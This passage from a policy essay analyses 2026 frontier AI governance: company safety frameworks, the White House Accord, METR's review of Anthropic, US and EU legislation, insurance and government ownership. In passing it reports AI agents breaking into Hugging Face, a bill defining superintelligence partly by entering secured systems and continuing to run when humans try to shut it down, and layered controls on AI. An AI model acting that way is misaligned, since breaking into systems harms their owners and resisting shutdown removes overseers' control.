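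Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. But some demanding future measures, including a high standard of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic no longer promises to follow on its own.

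The company now relies more on weighing risks against benefits. Every three to six months, it must publish a report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It still has a duty to delay, but only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay if it falls short? |
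|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes |
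| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises do not require Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. That is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic answers that pausing alone would do the most harm in that situation. The company says it remains free to pause at any time and would strongly consider it, but outsiders cannot rely on this as they could on a promise.

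Anthropic also allows itself to argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already create. This can be a sound reason to proceed, but it becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose five companies each independently create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Together they create a chance of about 9.6 per cent. If one withdraws, the chance falls only to about 7.8 per cent, so each can argue that its withdrawal would leave most of the danger in place. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

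By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions make a sudden collapse of standards less likely, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change or disappear.

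A careless release by a third company could therefore weaken both frameworks. It would give OpenAI grounds to adjust its safeguards, and could free Anthropic from its duty to match careful competitors' protections.

### What companies gave up in 2026

Despite these clauses, both companies delayed valuable work in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on models it was preparing for release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time, and that many research projects on Astra and cybersecurity had stopped until they could meet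 a tougher security standard. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's release followed in late September.

OpenAI took the first of these steps within weeks of the break-in, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. But it was rewriting its framework just as its models began to reach the thresholds. Karnofsky would expect a company to revise its rules then, since it learns most when it has to apply them. A critic can reply that a limit does little if the company can change it once its models reach it. The stopped work is evidence that OpenAI's rules constrained it to some extent in August, but whether they still do depends on the new framework.

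Caution delayed Anthropic's models and drew staff away from capability work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, relays Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. In November he announced that the company was pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Scripps News reports that he called the resulting delays "costly". Pretraining of the next model was also delayed by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from core capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

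Constantin reports that Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait gives staff time to find faults in a model before it influences its successors. Amodei calls it an experiment that the company may extend, and he wants a federal law to impose a longer wait on everyone. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the wait delays progress by much less than 14 days. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. The distinction can be hard to draw, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

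Outsiders cannot easily check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when it has made enough progress. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. This makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice, but it also makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

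The company kept selling new products in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. Some development also continued. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, cites Amodei's comment that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic did make real sacrifices, but it chose them itself and protected much of its current business.

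### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It gives self-regulation a common form. Much of its text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

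- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside
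- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

Each layer checks the ones before it. If engineers switch off a safeguard for a test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, the internal team should notice. If that team is under pressure to stay quiet, an outside auditor may not be, and the auditor can report to directors who do not run the project. The first layer also covers training, so a company could not excuse a dangerous model by saying it had never gone on sale.

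The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that ignores its auditor would break a promise but not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have kept their word. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might narrow the difference. They also accepted that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

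The Accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It commits them to checking that their models behave as intended, but not to waiting for safety research to catch up. A company could pass every audit and still double its rate of progress. Basu (2026) summed up the Accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

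This omission probably made the Accord easier to sign. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as supporters of Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an opponent. Yet Nvidia signed the Accord alongside those three companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised the signatories' promised controls and audits as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. His post did not mention pace. His reasoning suggests that good controls are enough to make a model safe, in which case a careful company has no need to slow down. Amodei disagrees because he thinks AI is advancing faster than the controls. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, although his own company has done much to promote self-regulation.

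### Duties to investors

Anthropic became answerable to a much larger group of owners when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures might cost it revenue and slow its models' progress relative to competitors. Because of that warning, these investors have little basis for complaining that the company hid its intentions, but they can still press it to change them.

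Shareholders have less to gain than the public from a delay that reduces risk, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. In the earlier example, a delay that cost $10 billion was worthwhile if it cut the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe wiped out a company worth $1.3 trillion, its owners would bear only 13 per cent of the damage. For them, the same delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability by more than about 0.77 points, nearly eight times as much. The other 87 per cent is a hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on others when one developer speeds up. Shareholders would also suffer from the catastrophe as members of the public, but a fund manager's performance figures do not include that harm.

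Anthropic's directors have some protection against this pressure because the company is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business arm has been since its restructuring. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that such a company must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but that its board decides how to weigh them. Directors may therefore choose safety over profit, but the duty doesn't specify when they must.

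The market's first response to a delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and studying data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated the pace had nearly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the baseline. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, it was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

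The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Employees answered quickly, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. The index could also exaggerate the acceleration, because it measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

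Even so, by this estimate Anthropic would still progress faster than it used to, despite the six-week delay. If all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the remaining 46 weeks at 1.9 times the old rate would still bring about 1.7 times as much progress as a full year at the old rate. This overstates the loss, because smaller-scale work continues during the delay. The result is 1.15 times at the bottom of METR's range and about 2.7 times at the top.

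Amodei published his first call for a slowdown while METR's review was under way, so his company was accelerating as he asked the industry to slow down. Critics may see this as hypocrisy, but it is also what one would expect if, as he believes, competition keeps companies from slowing down separately. Either way, it counts against relying on companies' good intentions to control the pace. But METR finished its review before the November measures began, so it could not have tested whether they work.

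The acceleration also tested Anthropic's revised framework. thezvi reports in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatically faster research. Anthropic soon agreed and did not use the vagueness of the definition to avoid the conclusion, which counts in the framework's favour. Crossing the threshold requires the company to strengthen security, monitor internal development and, if the public version of a risk report leaves out important information, obtain an outside review. It does not in itself require the company to stop. The policy would require a delay only given certain evidence about competitors, and clear evidence of a lead is hard to find while the leading American companies remain so close together.

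Anthropic gave METR more access than it was obliged to give the public, but it controlled what readers could see and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. Openness and safety do conflict here, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position, and readers cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Companies have promised to admit evaluators permanently, and those evaluators could judge this from inside. So far, according to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect intellectual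 property.

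## Binding public rules for AI companies

A company can drop its own safety limits when they become expensive, so supporters of binding rules want governments to impose duties that it cannot drop. Their best argument is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company (a hazard externality), so a board that served its shareholders faithfully would accept some risks that are bad for everyone else.

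Lawsuits cannot close this gap by themselves, because a court acts after the harm and cannot collect more than the company owns. A regulator can require safeguards beforehand. A rival's carelessness can weaken the promises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but a statutory duty binds all companies equally and at the same time, whatever their competitive position. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk.

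This is an argument for having some law, but not for any particular one. In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He at first supported only laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing, but after Mythos he called for stronger powers. Current laws and bills differ mainly in the powers they give a public authority, which range from reading a company's safety plan to stopping the training of a model.

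### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

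Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. The law sets no required level of safety. This approach makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

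Under both laws, the state learns mostly what the company chooses to write down. Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit. An auditor can check whether staff ran the tests the company promised in its framework, but a company can pass by following a weak framework.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework, if followed, is good enough to keep that risk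 acceptable.

Auditors then need oversight themselves, since a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will prefer a lenient one. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have licensed private bodies to certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to seek a lenient certifier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verification, responds that under the FRONTIER Act the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work did not hold up in practice. This is a good check on verifiers who miss common faults, but a poor one for catastrophic risks, because a verifier's leniency might be discovered only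 after a catastrophe.

### Fines and market restrictions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

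The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to fix the model, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

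Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission will probably use its strongest powers after release. By then, the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. The Act also applies most strongly to models on the European market. It gives the Commission much less control over a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

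### Powers to stop a model

Amodei's November 2026 proposal would cover that gap. Stanton reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, internal use or training. Every frontier company would also have to give external evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

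Amodei would also regulate the use of AI to build better AI. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, and that regulators could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

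Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 120 days and normally starts using each one immediately to help build the next. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would have the newest model's help for only 30 of the 120 days and would use the older one for the rest. If AI later shortened the cycle to 60 days, no model could help build its immediate successor. The rule would therefore become more restrictive as development sped up. But it would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might try to avoid it by making many small improvements. Regulators would need a way to add these up.

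In June, Amodei compared this kind of regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The comparison supports testing before release but makes the available tests seem more reliable than they are. Aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, while nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI. A regulator would sometimes have to block a model on disputed evidence, so the procedure matters. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent the kind of arbitrary or secret decisions that companies feared after the ban on Fable.

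The FRONTIER Act sets a higher bar for intervention. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Amuse on X notes that the company could seek administrative review and, to a limited extent, go to court. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. A danger that builds slowly might not meet the bill's test until it was too late to act.

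Two other proposals would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline for reviewing a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill of November 2026. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a powerful model before release, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would also make testing before release compulsory once CAISI had the staff and technical capacity. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. Letting developers go ahead after a missed deadline protects them from delays at an understaffed agency, but it would also let a government weaken oversight by cutting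 the agency's budget.

| Law or proposal | What a public authority can do | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Read safety plans and incident reports, fine violations and, in Illinois, rely on an outside audit | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Test before release and recommend changes | No |
| EU AI Act | Demand documents, test models and fine developers | Yes, on the European market |
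| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | License verifiers and issue emergency orders | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | Review models for 30 to 60 days before release | Generally, until the developer follows the recommendations |
| Amodei's proposal | Test models and control their release, training and internal use | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |

Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think even Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell &amp; Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing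 models already have the first two to some degree. The bill might therefore ban products already on sale, or only future ones, depending on how many of the criteria a model had to meet and how fully.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models do to others, and let insurers work out which safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so an insurer that covered all of it would charge at least that much. If better safeguards halved the chance, the insurer could lower the annual premium by $50 million, and the developer would save money if the safeguards cost less than that each year. Companies with weaker safeguards would pay higher premiums even in years when nothing went wrong.

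For insurance to work, the law has to make developers liable, since otherwise they have little to insure. American law is unsettled on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm without being instructed to. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Insurers also need enough information to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. They could learn from a steady flow of hacking claims, but nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes.

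The insurer must also be able to pay. Suppose the possible loss is $10 trillion and the policy covers only $20 billion. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of disaster then costs society an average of $10 billion a year, but costs the insurer only $20 million. The premium would reflect 0.2 per cent of the expected loss, and the developer would have little reason to reduce the rest.

American nuclear law addresses part of this problem by requiring each reactor operator to buy private insurance and all operators to contribute if an accident's costs exceed that coverage, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give each AI company a financial reason to watch the others, but it would cover far less than $10 trillion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer had risked a much larger, uninsurable disaster. Companies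 would then pay for some of that risk before the worst happened, but only if smaller accidents came first. Compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to fraud and break-ins than to catastrophes, which are the strongest reason for regulation.

### Retreats in Brussels and London

Binding rules depend on legislators, who also worry about growth and foreign rivals. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards were late and that European companies needed relief from costs and paperwork. The Omnibus did little direct damage to frontier safety, because it left the start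 date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. But it showed that legal deadlines can also slip if a legislature decides that competitors are getting ahead.

Britain has not yet adopted binding rules for frontier AI companies. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place such rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it took office, ministers repeatedly postponed the bill, reportedly in part to stay in step with the Trump administration. A government update on AI in September 2026 still did not list a bill, and a parliamentary committee called for legislation and a single regulator the same month. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best government testers in the world, but it depends on developers to give it access. A country with a modest market has reason to fear that developers would respond to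 strict rules by releasing their models elsewhere first, though less so when several countries adopt the same rules.

### Who may regulate in the United States

The American dispute is about whether states may regulate at all. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues on democratic grounds for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. While Congress does nothing, he argues, California legislators in effect govern 300 million Americans, most of whom never voted for them. He also thinks that laws based on remote risks of disaster prevent the experiments that would make AI safer. His argument is strongest when Congress replaces state rules with its own, because pre-emption without a federal standard would leave those Americans with no frontier rules.

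The industry came close to getting that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, later estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA's economist assumed that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption, and about $561 billion of the estimate is the extra tax revenue that would result. His analysis also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while OpenAI's blueprint names only three state laws on frontier safety, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of frontier rules.

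President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. No court had settled the matter by the end of November. But pressure can change state laws even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department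 were pending.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". States develop and test rules first, then Congress adopts what they agree on, adds a role for CAISI and pre-empts state laws on the same frontier risks. The plan would leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child protection, and would not give companies general immunity from lawsuits. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and people in states without a frontier law would gain protection. The drawback is that California could no longer respond to a new danger before Congress did, even though OpenAI credits the states with working out the rules.

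Lawmakers have tried to limit that drawback. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan in which pre-emption of state laws on AI development would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

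On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a different approach, in which federal law would be a floor: states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. Amodei also wants a floor, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with every rule. A floor preserves states' ability to react quickly, but a company may still face many sets of rules. Courts will also have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one when, for example, it requires fewer audits but faster incident reports.

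### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

A more precise version of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in the debate over these bills is that compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear most easily. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. The main concern in Amuse on X, which relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, is that if only a few verifiers hold licences, a new developer could run out of money while it waits for an appointment.

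Open-weight developers also complain that some proposed rules favour closed models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down. A company can do this with a model it runs on its own servers, but not with one it has published, because the copies run on other people's machines. OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and to have each system judged together with its safeguards, which users of an open-weight model can remove. Companies that charge for closed models stand to gain whenever such a rule removes a cheaper alternative.

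SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address the burden on smaller companies. SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to have a verifier. The bill would also have a federal watchdog check each year whether there were enough verifiers and whether new ones could enter the market. These thresholds protect small competitors but sacrifice some safety, because revenue doesn't measure what a model can do and a company with little revenue could still build a dangerous one.

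Some of the burden on open-weight models follows from a real difference in risk, since nobody can recall a published model after discovering a flaw. This justifies stricter tests before publication for models with dangerous capabilities, but not a shutdown rule that applies to every advanced open-weight model, including harmless ones.

A sponsor's motives matter less than whether its proposed rule tracks danger and how much the rule constrains the sponsor. The blocking power and waiting period that Amodei proposes would apply first to the most capable models, including Anthropic's own. They would also force rivals to pay for precautions that Anthropic has already begun to take. That helps Anthropic, but holding competitors to the same precautions is also the purpose of a common rule. OpenAI's blueprint does worse on these criteria. It would give OpenAI relief from state frontier laws while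 letting the company decide whether to release a model that government testers considered unsafe.

### After the November 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for all these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many races outside some local contests. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

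Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

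Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because his party lost so badly and AI companies will soften their opposition. National Law Review is more doubtful, and warns that comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Trump has given little sign of changing his mind. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes his statement that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

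The difficulty is already visible in Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that she is adding the weaker form of pre-emption, as well as disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and amendments that satisfy Democrats may lose the Republican votes the bill needs. Democrats also disagree among themselves, with proposals ranging from federal safety standards to a charter for AI companies like the one banks need.

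Members of Congress can also attach a measure to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which a president is reluctant to veto, and both parties support tighter controls on chip exports. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. States may act sooner, since the Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. Disclosure and audit rules could therefore spread in 2027 even if Trump vetoes every AI bill, but a federal power to block training almost certainly needs his signature.

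## Governments as owners or partners in AI development

Regulation can block a dangerous model, but it can't easily make companies share their advances with allies or build defences that nobody will pay for. Some writers therefore want the state to take part in building frontier AI, as a customer, a partner or the owner. They argue that frontier AI will decide how powerful countries are and that it could cause a catastrophe. If both are true, profit is a poor guide to what companies should build, because shareholders would bear only a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe or a decline in national power.

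Companies may also need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models, according to a finding by the research organisation RAND cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The stakes would be highest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improved itself fast enough. Hardly anyone would want a private company in that position. The case for government ownership or partnership is weaker if AI changes the world gradually, as electricity did, because governments would then have time to regulate companies and buy what they make.

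The main proposals, in rough order of state involvement, would divide control and profits as follows.

| Arrangement | Who owns the models? | Who can order a halt? | Who receives the profits? | Which aim comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing and secure facilities | Companies | Companies, unless a law says otherwise | Companies | Economic benefit and national interest |
| Public shareholding | Companies | Companies, or the state if its shares carry a veto | Shareholders, including the public | Economic benefit |
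| Allied public-private partnership | The partnership | Mainly the US government | Companies and member states | National interest, shared with allies |
| Multinational laboratory | A treaty organisation | The organisation or its members | Member states | Safety |
| National crash programme or nationalization | The state | The state | The state | Usually national interest |

### Buying AI and buying shares

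A government that buys AI can use it for public purposes without running an AI laboratory. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes how government scientists connected the public supercomputer Frontier to Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes improvements to code. One of them, Oscar Hernandez, said work that could take months or years then took days. As a customer, the government can negotiate over price and use, including military use, but the company still decides what to build next.

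The government could also guard companies' models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should keep out criminal gangs. Stopping a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and let officials examine their finances and relationships. Companies are unlikely to adopt such measures on their own, because they would slow research and drive away recruits.

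Public shareholding is mainly a way to share AI profits. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman was suggesting a 5 per cent stake in each leading company. At the valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 for each US resident. The public would receive that money only if the fund sold shares or the company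 paid dividends.

Abdullahi (2026) points to the conflict of interest when a state regulates a company it partly owns, in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The financial conflict would be small at first. A delay that cost shareholders $10 billion would cost a 5 per cent owner $500 million, which is very little compared with a national catastrophe. The political conflict could be larger if voters came to expect payments from the fund.

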